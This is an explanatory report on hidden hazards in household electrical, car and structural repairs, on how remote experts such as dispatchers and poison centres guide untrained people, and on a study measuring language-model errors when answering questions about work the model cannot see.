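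WorkSafeNB, the safety regulator in New Brunswick, Canada, reports in *Electrical Pencil Testers Can Be Shocking* (2022) that even a certified electrician suffered burns after a voltage-testing pen showed no voltage. The regulator still calls these pens important safety devices, and rightly so, because one that lights up gives a warning the user would not otherwise have had.

A multimeter set to DC voltage will read close to zero on a live mains wire, and one set to measure current or resistance can cause a short circuit. According to ESA's *Multimeter Safety* (2026), from Ontario's electrical regulator, an electrician suffered extensive burns while using an approved meter with its leads in the wrong sockets. A photograph taken before the probes go near a wire can show the dial setting and the sockets in use, details that a typed message such as "it reads zero" leaves out.

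### Power that stays after the switch is off

The main switch disconnects the house from the meter, but the cable from the street to the switch stays live. SafeWork NSW's *Electrical hazards when working in ceiling spaces safety alert* (2017) followed two deaths in Australian roofs. A carpenter repairing a roof touched damaged wiring on the supply side of the meter box, and an electrician touched live wiring above a duplex. A ceiling space can also contain circuits that feed a neighbour's half of the building.

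Solar panels, home batteries and generators can keep wires live after the grid supply is switched off. In daylight, the wires between solar panels and the inverter, which converts their output into mains current, stay live even when the inverter is off. A portable generator plugged into a socket can feed the whole electrical panel while the main switch is off. For workers who are not electricians, SafeWork NSW suggests turning on lights or appliances to confirm that the power is off, with a non-contact pen as an extra check. These checks are reasonable for someone who only needs to move around in a roof, but they are not enough for someone about to handle a conductor.

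Some appliances stay charged after they are turned off. A microwave oven contains a capacitor, which stores electricity, and a resistor that drains it once the oven is off. Technical Safety BC, a Canadian regulator that investigated an incident with an oven that ran at 3,700 volts, says draining takes up to a minute. Panasonic's *Inverter warnings* gives about 30 seconds for the company's own design.

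The voltage falls according to V = V₀e^(−t/RC), where V₀ is the starting voltage, t the time, R the resistance and C the capacitance. For a 1-microfarad capacitor at 2,000 volts with a 10-million-ohm resistor, RC is 10 seconds, so about 100 volts remain after 30 seconds and about 5 volts after a minute. If the resistor has failed, the formula no longer applies and the charge can stay for much longer. CPSC's *Electrocution Hazard with Do-It-Yourself Repairs of Microwave Ovens* warns that an unplugged oven can cause serious injury if internal parts have failed. A microwave that needs repair already has a failed part, which may be the resistor, so an assistant can't treat a waiting time as proof of safety.

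### Cars

A jack supports a car on a small pad and can tip if the car moves. When one corner rises, the body tilts around the wheels on the ground, so the lifting point moves sideways as well as up. A trolley jack rolls to follow it on smooth concrete but digs into gravel. The brakes may also hold less than the user expects. On many cars the handbrake acts only on the rear wheels, so lifting the rear removes most of its grip. "Park" may not hold a front-wheel-drive automatic once one front wheel is off the ground, because the gears between the front wheels let the wheel still on the ground turn.

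Slopes are easy to underestimate, especially in a photograph taken with the phone tilted to match the car. On a 3-degree slope, gravity pulls a 1,500-kilogram car downhill with a force equal to the weight of about 79 kilograms (1,500 × sin 3°). Leaning on a spanner to free a tight bolt adds a sideways push.

Axle stands are rigid supports that hold a vehicle up after a jack has raised it. Besides the usual advice about chocks and firm ground, HSE's *Fatal accidents while working on incorrectly supported vehicles* says the stands must sit under a strong point of the vehicle. HSE's *Working under vehicles* describes a lorry that slipped from a hydraulic jack and killed a trainee who was working beside an experienced mechanic. Stands were available but unused. HSENI's *Working under raised vehicles and machinery dangerous*, from Northern Ireland's regulator, rules out screwdrivers, nails and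 bolts as substitutes for a stand's locking pin. A user who writes "it's on stands" may have used a screwdriver as the pin and see no reason to mention it.

Some car parts store energy that their appearance doesn't reveal. The nut on top of a suspension strut looks much like any other, but on many cars it holds down a compressed spring. A spring with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, squeezed by 15 centimetres, holds ½ × 25,000 × 0.15², or about 280 joules, the same energy as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from nearly three metres. Airbags contain an explosive charge, and their control unit keeps a reserve of electricity so that they can still fire if a crash cuts off the battery. The user therefore has to disconnect the battery and then wait for the time given in the manufacturer's manual. Somebody who asks how to remove a steering wheel or a seat may not think of the airbag.

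Petrol vapour is heavier than air and settles in pits and along floors, where a dropped lamp or a power tool can ignite it. A drained tank can be more dangerous than a full one because it holds vapour mixed with air. HSE's *Vehicle Repair* warns of explosions when tanks are drained or repaired. The user may smell a leak, but people get used to a smell within minutes.

Hybrid and electric cars have batteries of several hundred volts, usually connected by orange cables. Disconnecting the ordinary 12-volt battery does not make these cars safe to work on. A trained technician opens a separate disconnect, waits for the capacitors to drain and measures the voltage. Even then, the battery pack stays live inside its case.

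Brake faults can stay hidden until the car moves. To fit new pads, the user pushes the pistons back, so the first few presses of the pedal may do almost nothing. Pumping the pedal before driving off restores normal braking. Air in the fluid makes the pedal feel soft because air compresses much more easily than fluid. Old fluid contains water, which can boil on a long descent and make the brakes fail, even if they worked well in the driveway.

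### Walls, ceilings and old materials

The weight of a house travels to the ground along a load path, from the roof through the walls or beams below it to the foundations. A wall is load-bearing if it forms part of that path. If floor joists span 4 metres on each side of a wall 3 metres long, the wall carries half of each span, or 12 square metres of floor. At a design load of 200 kilograms per square metre, which allows for furniture and a roomful of people, that comes to 2,400 kilograms.

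A wall's surface may not show whether it is load-bearing. A thin wall of timber and plasterboard can carry a floor, and a solid brick wall may support only its own weight. By knocking on a wall, the user can mostly learn only what it's made of. The direction of the joists is a better clue, because a wall that runs across them often supports them. But a wall that runs alongside the joists may still hold up a beam or a roof strut, or brace the house against wind. A wall that once carried nothing may also have taken on weight later, from a loft conversion or from a floor that sagged onto it.

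Removing a load-bearing wall doesn't always bring the ceiling down at once. An empty floor may weigh only 50 kilograms per square metre, a quarter of the design load, and the remaining timbers may hold that for a while. The user sees the ceiling still up and concludes that the wall was unnecessary. The ceiling may sag over the following months or give way when people fill the room above.

Cables and pipes usually run straight up, down or sideways from the fittings they serve, but an earlier owner may have run some diagonally. A handheld detector can find many cables and pipes, but it may miss plastic water pipes and deeply buried cables. Detectors that sense voltage work only while the cable is live, so the user should scan with the power on and then turn it off before drilling.

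Nobody can reliably identify asbestos by eye. Only a laboratory can confirm it, and careless sampling releases the fibres. Builders put it in ceiling coatings, floor tiles, pipe insulation and boards, and any British house built before 2000 may contain some. In the United States, lead paint is mostly in houses built before 1978, where it may lie under several newer coats. Sanding turns it into dust that harms children's brains without early symptoms. A negative result for either material covers only the spot sampled. HSE warns that older car brake linings may also contain asbestos, and warns against blowing out the dust.

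Screws and bolts corrode where they enter damp wood or masonry, while their heads stay clean and painted. An old hall light may have hung for thirty years from two screws in crumbling plaster, but that is little evidence that the screws would hold a heavier one.

### Repairs that seem to have worked

A new light can work even if one of its connections is loose, so the user may report success and end the conversation without either side noticing the fault. If a loose screw in a socket adds half an ohm of resistance, a heater drawing 10 amperes will produce 50 watts of heat inside the socket (10² × 0.5). The breaker won't trip, because 10 amperes is a normal current. The danger is mostly in sockets, cookers and heaters, because a modern hall light draws too little current for the same fault to warm the screw much.

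Plug-in solar panels, which people hang on a balcony and connect to an ordinary socket, can cause a similar delayed fire. In PV Tech's *US plug-in solar*, Ken Boyce, an engineer at the product-testing company UL Solutions, says the panels add current downstream of the breaker. A 15-ampere breaker can let 15 amperes through while the panels add another 5, so part of the cable may carry 20. Boyce says a glowing connection could take weeks or months to become a fire hazard. Without extra protection, the blades of the panel's plug can also be live after someone unplugs it.

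Boyce (2026), in *Opening Statement for Legislative Committee Hearing on PIPV*, said that current from solar panels can also damage the devices that cut off the power when current leaks to earth, for instance through a person. A damaged device may go on supplying power but no longer protect anyone, so a user who replaces an outdoor socket would notice nothing wrong.

UL Solutions sells certification and wrote the standard it wants these products to meet, so it gains from stricter rules. None of the products it bought for testing complied, but the standard dates only from this year, and manufacturers probably designed many of them before it existed. The reasoning about currents holds regardless of who makes it. Neither statement includes a count of actual fires.

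### What each test can settle

The table gives a sign or test for each hazard. "User" means a careful householder with the right equipment, though the law in some places allows householders to do less than the table suggests.

| Hazard | Main reason it is unseen | Sign or test | Who can do it | What a clear result does not rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong breaker off | Undocumented work | Proving dead at the fitting | User or electrician | Someone turning the supply back on |
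| Second circuit in the box | Behind a surface | Testing every conductor | User or electrician | A wire that a timer or second switch has turned off for now |
| Shared neutral | No camera can show it | Clamp meter, then a test after separating the wires | Electrician | Equipment on the other circuit that starts later |
| Solar, battery or generator supply | User doesn't know it matters | Looking for panels, extra switches and labels | User looks, electrician isolates | Unlabelled equipment or a neighbour's cable |
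| Charged capacitor | No camera can show it | Measurement with a suitably rated meter | Appliance technician | Charge in another capacitor |
| Car slipping off its support | User doesn't know it matters | Checking ground, chocks and stands, then a firm push before going under | User | Rust inside the lifting point, or a harder pull on a bolt |
| Compressed spring or charged airbag | No camera can show it | Looking up the part in the manual | User looks, mechanic does the work | Non-standard parts from an earlier repair |
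| Fuel vapour | No camera can show it | Smell, or a gas detector | User smells, trained person measures | Vapour in a pit or an "empty" tank |
| High-voltage car system | Behind a surface | Orange cables, then measurement after disconnection | User looks, trained technician measures | Live parts inside the battery pack |
| Brake fault | Harm comes later | Firm pedal, no leaks, slow trial off the road | User or mechanic | Failure when hot or under hard braking |
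| Load-bearing wall | Behind a surface | Joist direction, walls above and below, drawings | User looks, structural engineer decides | For the user's look: loads from later alterations |
| Buried cable or pipe | Behind a surface | Detector, with the power on | User | Plastic pipes, and deep or dead cables |
| Asbestos or lead paint | Harm comes later | Laboratory analysis | Trained sampler and laboratory | Material that nobody sampled |
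| Decayed fixing | Behind a surface | Probing the wood or masonry around it | User or builder | Corrosion deeper in the joint |

Two tests that find no hazard are better evidence than one only if they fail for different reasons. In the hall, a new bulb that goes out with the breaker and a voltage pen that stays dark seem to confirm each other, but both would miss an intact shared neutral. Turning off the main switch before separating the wires, and then testing the loose ends with a two-pole tester, guards against that possibility.

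## What have human experts learned about guiding other people's hands?

A voltage test protects the user in the hall only if someone can remotely guide them to do it properly. People already give this kind of guidance. Ambulance call-takers talk strangers through resuscitation, grid controllers tell colleagues many miles away which high-voltage switch to open, and poison centres advise parents whose child has swallowed a household chemical. The experiment most similar to a household repair used a bicycle.

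### A bicycle, a manual and a voice

Guidance depends on common ground, the knowledge that two people have and know they share. Two electricians have some before they speak, because each can assume the other knows what a neutral is. They add to it as they talk, and if they are standing in the same hall, each can see a ladder there and knows the other can too. An assistant and a householder start with much less. When the householder writes "ok it's off", the two have not yet established what "off" means.

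Kraut, Fussell and Siegel (2003), in *Visual Information as a Conversational Resource in Collaborative Physical Tasks*, tested how far talking can make up for this. They asked 60 students to replace a bicycle's seat, adjust its front brakes and fit its front derailleur, which moves the chain between the gear wheels at the pedals. Every student wore a small screen that displayed a repair manual. Some worked alone, while others could talk to a bicycle repair expert in another room.

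With the expert's help, the mean time for a repair fell from 16.5 minutes to 7.5, and quality rose from 51% to 79% of the points on a checklist of items such as whether the saddle was level. *Collaboration in Performance of Physical Tasks*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Kraut, Miller and Siegel, adds that 93% of the students with an expert finished all three repairs, against 62% of those without. Having the expert saved nine minutes per repair, while students whose mechanical skill was one standard deviation above average finished only about 2.4 minutes sooner.

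The students who worked alone had instructions too, so the gain came from having someone to talk to. The experts had to answer every question as well as they could, check on any student who had been silent for a minute, and speak up when a student was doing something wrong or about to. An assistant that only replies to messages can answer questions, but it can't check on a user who has gone silent or interrupt one who is making a mistake.

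Some of the experts could also see the bicycle through a camera on the student's head. Their students did not finish more repairs, or work faster or better, than students who had only a voice link to their expert. The experiment split 60 people among four arrangements, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The video was also too coarse for close-ups and lagged when the student moved.

The camera did change how people talked. Students described the state of the job, for example by naming the part they were holding, about 55 times per session without the camera and 40 times with it. Experts who could see the job gave more help before anyone asked for it. They also answered 56% of the students' descriptions with help, compared with 42% when they had no picture, apparently because a student who described something the expert could already see probably wanted help with it.

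The students without a camera made up for the missing picture by saying more, which probably largely explains why they did as well as the others. Users of a household assistant may say much less, as TWIZ-v2 users did on Alexa. The bicycle result is therefore stronger evidence for voice guidance when people report what they are doing than when they mostly say "next".

### Standing beside the bicycle

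In a second experiment, Kraut and colleagues had 25 students each do one repair with help by voice alone, one with voice and video, and one with the helper standing next to them. Repairs took about 9 minutes side by side and about 13 minutes in both remote arrangements. Side-by-side pairs used 80 utterances per repair, compared with 123 by voice alone and 138 with video.

The video pairs talked the most, partly because they had to discuss the picture. Students asked whether the helper could see the table or the part they were pointing at, and moved their heads until the helper could. The helpers had no way to point at anything, and one had to ask whether the student was loosening or tightening a part. In a side-by-side session, another student said the tightening was hardest, and the helper immediately replied that the student was loosening it. A helper on the telephone would have had no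 reason to doubt the student's mistaken description.

The helper's expertise made no significant difference to the speed of the repair. Nine of the 12 helpers were novices who had taken part earlier as workers and then watched a training video. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter, because only three helpers were professionals and the novices had already practised the same repairs. For a routine repair, a helper may only need to know that particular job. But a helper who has learned only the standard job may not recognise an unusual one, such as a hall ceiling box that contains two circuits.

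### What a better picture changes

Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013), in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*, replaced the bicycle with a puzzle on a computer screen, which let them control exactly what the helper saw. The helper knew the finished pattern and told a partner in another room which pieces to place where. Each of the three experiments used different pairs, so the times in the table can be compared only within an experiment.

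| Experiment | Helper's view of the partner's work | Mean time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (12 pairs) | None | 75 seconds |
| | Three seconds late | 69 seconds |
| | Live | 51 seconds |
| 2 (32 pairs) | Snapshots that the partner chose to send | 73 seconds |
| | Live | 50 seconds |
| | Rotated, sometimes mirrored | 86 seconds |
| | Same way up as the partner's | 37 seconds |
| 3 (24 pairs) | None | 92 seconds |
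| | Area the size of one piece | 68 seconds |
| | Area the size of four pieces | 59 seconds |
| | Whole work area | 55 seconds |

A live picture helped here, unlike with the bicycle, probably because it was sharp and steady and the partner didn't have to aim a camera. A three-second delay removed most of the benefit. The picture helped most when the pieces were hard to describe. Without a view, pairs were much slower with tartan pieces than with plain colours, but with a live view they were almost as fast with tartan as with plain colours. For most householders, a tangle of old wires would be more like the tartan pieces, because it is hard to describe.

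With the rotated view, the helper could still compare the work with the target and tell whether it was right, but "to the left" no longer meant the same thing to both people. A user who photographs an open electrical panel with the phone turned sideways creates the same problem, and "the second breaker from the left" may send them to the wrong one. Naming the breaker by the number or words printed beside it avoids this.

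Helpers with a narrow view could still describe a piece, but they lost track of the job as a whole, and the pairs used more words to discuss whether a step was finished. One helper asked the partner to pan across the whole puzzle before continuing. A close-up of a terminal has the same limitation because it leaves out the ladder and the second cable.

These experiments measured speed, and nearly all the pairs solved their puzzles correctly, so the results are little help in judging whether a picture prevents dangerous mistakes. One exchange does resemble the trouble in the hall, though. A partner whose work was out of sight said he had "got it", and the helper kept describing the piece, because the words could mean either that he had understood or that he had the right piece in his hand. The helper moved on only after hearing it a second time, and still couldn't check that the partner was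 right.

### Recognising a cardiac arrest by telephone

An ambulance call-taker has to work out whether a person's heart has stopped by questioning a caller who may never have seen it happen. One common method uses two questions that the caller can answer without making a diagnosis: is the person awake, and are they breathing normally? If both answers are no, the call-taker starts giving resuscitation instructions. Trainers call this "no, no, go", and it is part of a Swedish course for dispatchers described in *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle* (Claesson, Hult and colleagues, 2024).

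The word "normally" matters because the brainstem can keep triggering gasps, called agonal breathing, for some minutes after the heart stops. The gasps move the chest and make a noise but supply little oxygen. A caller who is asked "Is he breathing?" sees the movement and honestly says yes.

Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *All sorts of colours of emotions*, interviewed 30 call-handlers from seven British dispatch centres. Some could hear gasps in the background while the caller insisted that the patient was breathing. New staff found it harder to disagree with the caller, and one had learned from an audit of her calls that she had missed agonal breathing. Several said that "breathing" and "bleeding" sound alike on a bad line.

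To check a patient's breathing, the call-handler can ask the caller to say "now" at each breath. The call-handler can then time the breaths and make a judgement that the caller can't. A resting adult normally breathes every three to five seconds, so long or irregular gaps suggest gasping. But callers often say "now" once or twice and then stop, and the call-handler can't tell whether the patient has stopped breathing or the caller has stopped reporting. One handler with more than 18 years' experience said she had sometimes restarted the check five times in a single call.

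Claesson and colleagues report that published figures for the share of cardiac arrests dispatchers recognise range from 46% to 98%, but they do not explain the spread. Training, scripts and callers probably account for some of it, but differences in how studies define the recognition rate can produce a gap this large on their own. In *Telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a simulated environment* (2025), Caplliure-Llopis, Bonet and colleagues staged six emergency calls in Spain using a manikin, without telling the dispatchers the calls were simulated. The dispatchers recognised all six arrests, but took between 50 seconds and 3 minutes 48 seconds. Counting only arrests recognised within one minute would lower the rate for these calls from 100% to 50%. A study can also raise its rate by leaving out callers who are not beside the patient.

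### When the caller isn't sure

In *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025) listened to 375 calls from Western Australia that call-takers had classed as cardiac arrests, and sorted the callers' wording into 23 categories. Ambulance crews later confirmed an arrest in 320 of the calls (85%). The table shows some of the categories, and a call can appear in more than one.

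| What the caller said | Calls | Confirmed arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Dead, gone | 92 | 98% |
| Not breathing | 265 | 87% |
| Blue or purple | 23 | 83% |
| Unsure | 56 | 77% |
| Yes, breathing | 32 | 69% |
| Gasping | 11 | 64% |
| Laboured | 9 | 56% |

The 69% figure doesn't apply to all unconscious people whose callers say "yes, breathing", because the study included only calls in which the call-taker had already decided to treat the patient as being in cardiac arrest. Something else in the call had usually pointed that way. In 15 of those 32 calls, the caller also said at some point that the patient was not breathing. Perera and colleagues did not examine arrests that call-takers missed, so the study can't show how often a reassuring "yes" misled them.

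It does support the practice of treating doubt as an emergency. Chest compressions do relatively little harm to somebody whose heart is beating, while a missed cardiac arrest is usually fatal. Suppose p is the chance of an arrest, L is the harm of missing one and H is the harm of needless compressions. Telling the caller to start compressions is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p is greater than H/(H + L). If missing an arrest is 50 times worse than giving needless compressions, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. When a caller is unsure whether an unconscious person is breathing, the chance of an arrest is very likely higher than that.

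Persuading the caller to act is a separate problem. Nearly all the handlers Farquharson and colleagues interviewed mentioned distressed callers, patients too heavy to move, and fear of doing harm. Some care workers refused to move a patient on the floor because their employer's rules forbade lifting anyone who had fallen. Four handlers thought children were easier to guide than adults because children answered the questions and followed the instructions. If an adult firmly believes that the patient is dead, or that turning off the wall switch is enough, the guide first has to talk them out of it.

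Even willing callers carry out some instructions much better than others. In the Spanish simulations, all six callers, none of them trained, laid the manikin on its back and kept their arms straight, but only two pressed to the right depth and only two kept the right rhythm. Some dispatchers had never mentioned depth, so the callers were not to blame for every failure. Six people are too few to give reliable percentages, but the pattern is plausible, because five centimetres of compression is much harder to judge from above than whether a body is on its back.

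Caplliure-Llopis and colleagues suggest that video calls could help with this, although their own callers had only a telephone. Other trials, using manikins, have generally found that callers keep a better rhythm when the dispatcher can see them, but that setting up the video can delay the first compression. The delay matters in a cardiac arrest because each minute without resuscitation cuts the chance of survival by 7 to 10%. Fixing a dead hall light is less urgent, so the user has time to prop up the phone for a video call.

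### Saying it back

Grid controllers guide trained people who know the equipment, and messages still go wrong. NERC, which writes reliability rules for the North American grid, argues for stricter speech in its *Project 2007-02, COM-002-4 Operating Personnel Communications Protocols Rationale and Technical Justification*. It cites a review of nearly 400 switching mishaps at electricity companies, in which communication failures caused about 19% of the errors. A study of dispatchers at 18 companies put the share at 18%. Clearer speech could prevent at most about that share of errors, but these figures don't measure how much it actually prevents.

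The remedy is read-back, in which the receiver repeats an instruction and the sender confirms or corrects it before anyone acts. The standard COM-002-4 requires it for spoken instructions between two people that change or preserve the state of the grid:

1. The controller gives the instruction. Companies must specify in advance what to call the lines and substations that connect them to their neighbours.
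2. The receiver repeats it and waits, or asks to hear it again. The repetition need not be word for word.
3. The controller confirms a correct repetition. If the repetition is wrong or never comes, the controller gives the instruction again.
4. If the receiver doesn't respond or hasn't understood, the controller may take some other action instead.

Letting receivers paraphrase a message is more likely to expose a misunderstanding than having them repeat it word for word, which they can do without understanding it.

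FERC (2015), the US energy regulator, approved the standard partly because the inquiry into the August 2003 blackout had called for tighter communication, especially in emergencies. Operators use the same procedure in normal conditions and in emergencies, so they don't have to change habits when an emergency begins. Enforcement is stricter during an emergency, when any failure to use read-back breaks the rules. At other times, auditors mainly check whether a company trains its staff, reviews their calls at least once a year and corrects bad habits.

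Repeating an instruction takes seconds, but training people and proving that they comply is a bigger burden, and much of the argument was about who should carry it. NERC limited it for companies that only receive instructions. They have to train only the staff who might take such a call, and the controller's written statement can serve as proof instead of a recording. When FERC asked whether the rules should also cover the owners of lines and power stations, the organisations that answered said no. A council of regional grid operators called the issue an administrative concern more than a matter of reliability, and FERC left the owners out. None of the organisations that commented on the overall value of the standards opposed them.

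### Poison, gas and building inspections

American poison centres handle roughly two in three cases without sending anyone to hospital. The person who answers is usually a nurse or pharmacist trained in toxicology. They ask for the patient's age and weight, what the label says, how much is missing, when it happened and how the patient seems now. If symptoms are severe or they suspect self-harm, they refer the patient to hospital whatever the dose. For many common products, the centre also uses a fixed dose limit.

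When nobody knows the dose, the centre assumes the worst case. Suppose a 12-kilogram toddler is found with an open bottle of liquid paracetamol, and 60 millilitres are missing. Some was probably spilled, but the centre assumes the child drank all of it. At 32 milligrams per millilitre, that is 1,920 milligrams, or 160 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. American guidelines have long used 200 milligrams per kilogram as the single dose at which a young child needs hospital assessment, so even the worst case falls below it. If the parent isn't sure how full the bottle was beforehand, the centre has to assume it was full, and the answer may change.

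The method works because the label lists what is in the bottle and because many calls concern a small child who has tasted something fairly harmless. Neither condition holds for household wiring, so the two-in-three figure can't be used to estimate how many electrical questions an assistant could safely settle. Reasoning from the worst case does apply to repairs, because a user who doesn't know what a wall supports, for example, can't rule out that it supports the floor above.

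Gas emergency lines send someone to check a suspected leak rather than trying to settle it by telephone. In Britain, the operator tells the caller to put out flames, leave electrical switches alone, open doors and windows, and turn the gas off at the meter if it is safe to reach. These make-safe steps lower the danger without attempting a repair. An engineer then comes to the house, normally within an hour, or within two if the caller has stopped the leak. American gas companies generally tell people to leave first and telephone from outside. Under either system, a caller who reports that the smell has faded still gets a visit, because the caller's nose may have got used to it.

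Building inspectors use video more selectively. Many American building departments accept a video call for small, visible jobs such as a replacement water heater, though the rules vary locally. The inspector directs the camera, often starting with the house number, and may ask for a tape measure in the shot or a close-up of a label. Inspectors usually need to visit for complicated structural work or anything they can't see clearly. Over video, they also can't smell anything or feel whether a joint moves. They have to see new wiring before the plaster goes on. An assistant could likewise ask for a photograph before the user closes the ceiling box, while a missing earth connection is still visible.

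### A user with no training and no employer

The main thing that separates these services from a household assistant is what happens when the remote expert can't be sure.

| Remote expert | Person being guided | What the expert can do when in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance call-taker | Bystander, usually untrained | Start resuscitation, with an ambulance on its way |
| Grid controller | Trained operator | Repeat the instruction or take another action |
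| Poison centre | Parent or patient | Assume the largest possible dose and refer to hospital |
| Gas emergency line | Householder | Send an engineer |
| Building inspector | Owner or builder | Refuse approval until a visit |
| Repair assistant | User | Advise the user to stop, with nobody to send |

A script puts a specialist's knowledge into questions that someone else can ask. The Western Australian call-takers in *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* (Perera, Birnie and colleagues, 2023) had no clinical qualifications. After six weeks of training and eight weeks of supervised calls, they worked from a script, generally with two paramedics in the room to consult. This part of the method carries over well to software, which can ask the scripted questions in every conversation, including those where the user sounds sure.

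Repairs are more varied than cardiac arrests, however, so no pair of questions would cover them all. A script for each serious hazard is more practical than one for each job. Anyone about to go under a vehicle would get the same questions about the ground, the stands and the chocks, whether they had asked about an exhaust or an oil leak. Each script has to be short, because someone replacing a lamp has less reason to stay on the line than someone who has called an ambulance.

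Asking for observable signs transfers best, since the user needs no training. An assistant can ask what the jack is standing on, which the user can see and name, rather than whether the car is stable, which the user may not know enough to judge. It can also ask what else in the house went off when the user moved the switch. If the kitchen lights went out too, the user has probably moved a breaker, since a hall switch wouldn't normally do that. The method fails for hazards that the user can't perceive, such as voltage.

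The call-takers whom Perera and colleagues interviewed also relied on sounds that callers didn't mention. One said that listening becomes almost a sixth sense when the job is purely audio. In a typed conversation, an assistant that receives "ok done" can't hear that the user might be breathless at the top of a ladder or shouting to somebody at the panel.

Read-back is harder to use with householders. Operators do it because their employer trains them, reviews their calls and answers to a regulator. A householder would soon tire of repeating every step, so an assistant could ask for it only at the few steps where a misunderstanding might kill. A user in a hurry can say yes to "So you've turned off the breaker?" without thinking. Asking which breaker they turned off and what is written beside it makes them supply the answer, and somebody who has only flicked the wall switch will have nothing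 to read out.

Read-back has less mishearing to catch in a typed chat than on the telephone, because the instruction stays on the screen. It also can't catch an error that both sides share, such as a wrong label on the breaker, so the voltage test has to catch that.

A default action for cases of doubt works when following it causes much less trouble than being wrong. With the hall light, the user treats every wire as live, turns off the main switch and only has to put up with a dark house and a fridge without power for an hour. Turning off the main switch doesn't replace the voltage test, but it suits what untrained people do well, because it is more like laying a manikin on its back than pressing to the right depth.

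With a wall, the default is to leave it standing until a structural engineer has looked at it, which may cost several hundred pounds and delay work on the kitchen for weeks. A user who is confident that the wall carries no load has a motive to ignore that advice, and the assistant can't send an engineer as the gas emergency line does. The call-taker's default is also easier to follow in that it gives a frightened person something to do. Telling the user only to stop doesn't do this, but the assistant can at least suggest a useful next step, such as photographing the joists from the loft, which gives the user a reason to pause and leaves the engineer less to find out.

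## How do language models answer when they cannot see the job?

A call-taker who can't tell whether a patient is breathing has a rule to follow, but must first notice being unsure. An assistant also has to notice when it is unsure. Most current assistants run on a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce replies, and it can produce a fluent reply without detecting that it is unsure.

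The closest controlled evidence on how often models do this comes from a study of people changing a medical dressing. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) recorded what people asked when an adviser who couldn't see them talked them through the task, then gave the same questions to language models.

### Seventy-three patients and a voice

The 73 participants, whose average age was 72.5, were skin cancer patients waiting at a clinic for a surgeon to close their wounds. Each practised a 14-step dressing change on a mock facial wound while wearing a smartwatch and following spoken instructions. A medically trained researcher operated the voice, playing recorded instructions and answering any question the recordings didn't cover.

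This is a safer task than wiring a light, but the adviser is in much the same position.

Of the 73 patients, 57 asked 171 questions. They resolved 11 themselves, leaving 160 that needed a reply. For 67 of the 160 (42%), knowing the whole procedure was not enough to answer them. In 45 cases the answer depended on how something looked or had turned out, such as whether a piece of dressing was the right size. In 21 it depended on the patient's surroundings, as with "Is this the tape?", and in five on what the patient had already done. A few questions needed more than one of these facts. A householder might similarly ask "Is this the neutral?" or "Is that tight enough?"

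Some patients relied on the assistant to see for them much more than others did. After a patient asked a question that depended on the physical state of the job, 60% of that patient's later questions did too, compared with the 40% that the steps alone would predict. Nobody had told the patients what the assistant could perceive, and Bali and colleagues suggest that wearing it on the wrist may have encouraged them to treat it as someone in the room. The study didn't include an assistant on a screen for comparison, so this is only a guess. If it is right, a voice from a phone on a stepladder could have the same effect.

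### What seven models replied

Bali and colleagues then gave all 171 questions as text to GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model answered every question with three different amounts of background information.

| What the model had | Replies with at least one error, average of seven models |
|---|---|
| The current instruction and the conversation since then | 68% |
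| The same, plus all 14 steps | 63% |
| The same, plus all 14 steps and a four-page aftercare handout | 55% |

Even the best model made an error in 39% of its replies when it had all the background. The errors fell into five types. The examples below come from several models, including one the researchers tested later.

| Type of error | Situation | Faulty reply | Expert's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
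| Wrong advice | The patient can't tell which side of the non-stick dressing is which | The shiny side must face the wound | Either side is fine |
| Unseen state treated as known | The patient asks whether a packet is the Vaseline | It appears to be, so open it | The Vaseline packet has a label |
| Premature next step | The patient asks whether to throw away the gauze they have just removed | Throw it away, then wash the wound | Throw it away |
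| Question not answered | The patient seems to have confused the gauze with the dressing | Pat the wound dry with the gauze | A description of each, so that the patient can tell them apart |
| Known fact ignored | The patient has sprayed and wiped the counter, and asks how anyone knows it is clean | I don't know whether it is clean, so wipe it down | It should be clean, because you have cleaned it |

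The experts saw only the text the models saw. When that text left the answer unclear, the experts often replied in a different form, for instance by describing the tape instead of confirming that the patient was holding it.

The 55% error rate includes replies that weren't dangerous. Insisting on the shiny side, for example, is wrong but harmless. "Yes, that's the tape" counts as an error because the model couldn't know, though it would often have been true, since people frequently pick up the right thing. An assistant that confirmed every wire a householder called the neutral would probably also be right most of the time, so the user would have little reason to doubt it when it was wrong.

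GPT-4o sorted the replies into these types. Two people checked a tenth of them, but only for whether a reply contained an error at all, so the overall error rates are more reliable than the split between types. When models had all the background, wrong advice was still the largest group of errors for most of them, so a model can contradict correct instructions it has been given. Premature steps and claims about unseen things together made up about a third of the errors.

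### Knowing the next step too well

Adding the procedure's 14 steps reduced errors overall, but models brought in later steps more often. In 35 cases, a model stuck to the current step without the procedure but brought in a later one with it. The reverse happened in seven cases. Bali and colleagues reviewed these cases by hand and found the increase in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, a patient who was supposed to be washing their hands asked, "Do I do it?" Without the procedure, GPT-4o told them to wash their hands. With it, GPT-4o added that they could then put the bag of supplies on the counter.

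The 35 new cases are only about 3% of the 1,197 pairs of replies compared. Adding the aftercare handout had no similar effect, which suggests that the list of steps was responsible rather than the extra text alone. The list showed what came next but gave no information about whether the patient had finished.

Hearing the next step too early is mostly a nuisance with a dressing, but it could be dangerous when someone is replacing a light, because the step after "switch off the circuit" may be "disconnect the wires". A guide gives the assistant a stronger cue to move on, but no more evidence that the circuit is dead. The models made more errors without the procedure than with it, so removing the guide would be a poor remedy. The guide should instead state what the user must establish before each step, as well as the step itself.

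### Telling the model not to guess

An obvious remedy is to instruct the model not to guess. Bali and colleagues told the models not to infer anything about the patient that they couldn't observe. If a fact was missing, the models were to describe what to look for, give a standard to check against, or ask. They also had to stay on each step until the conversation had established that it was complete.

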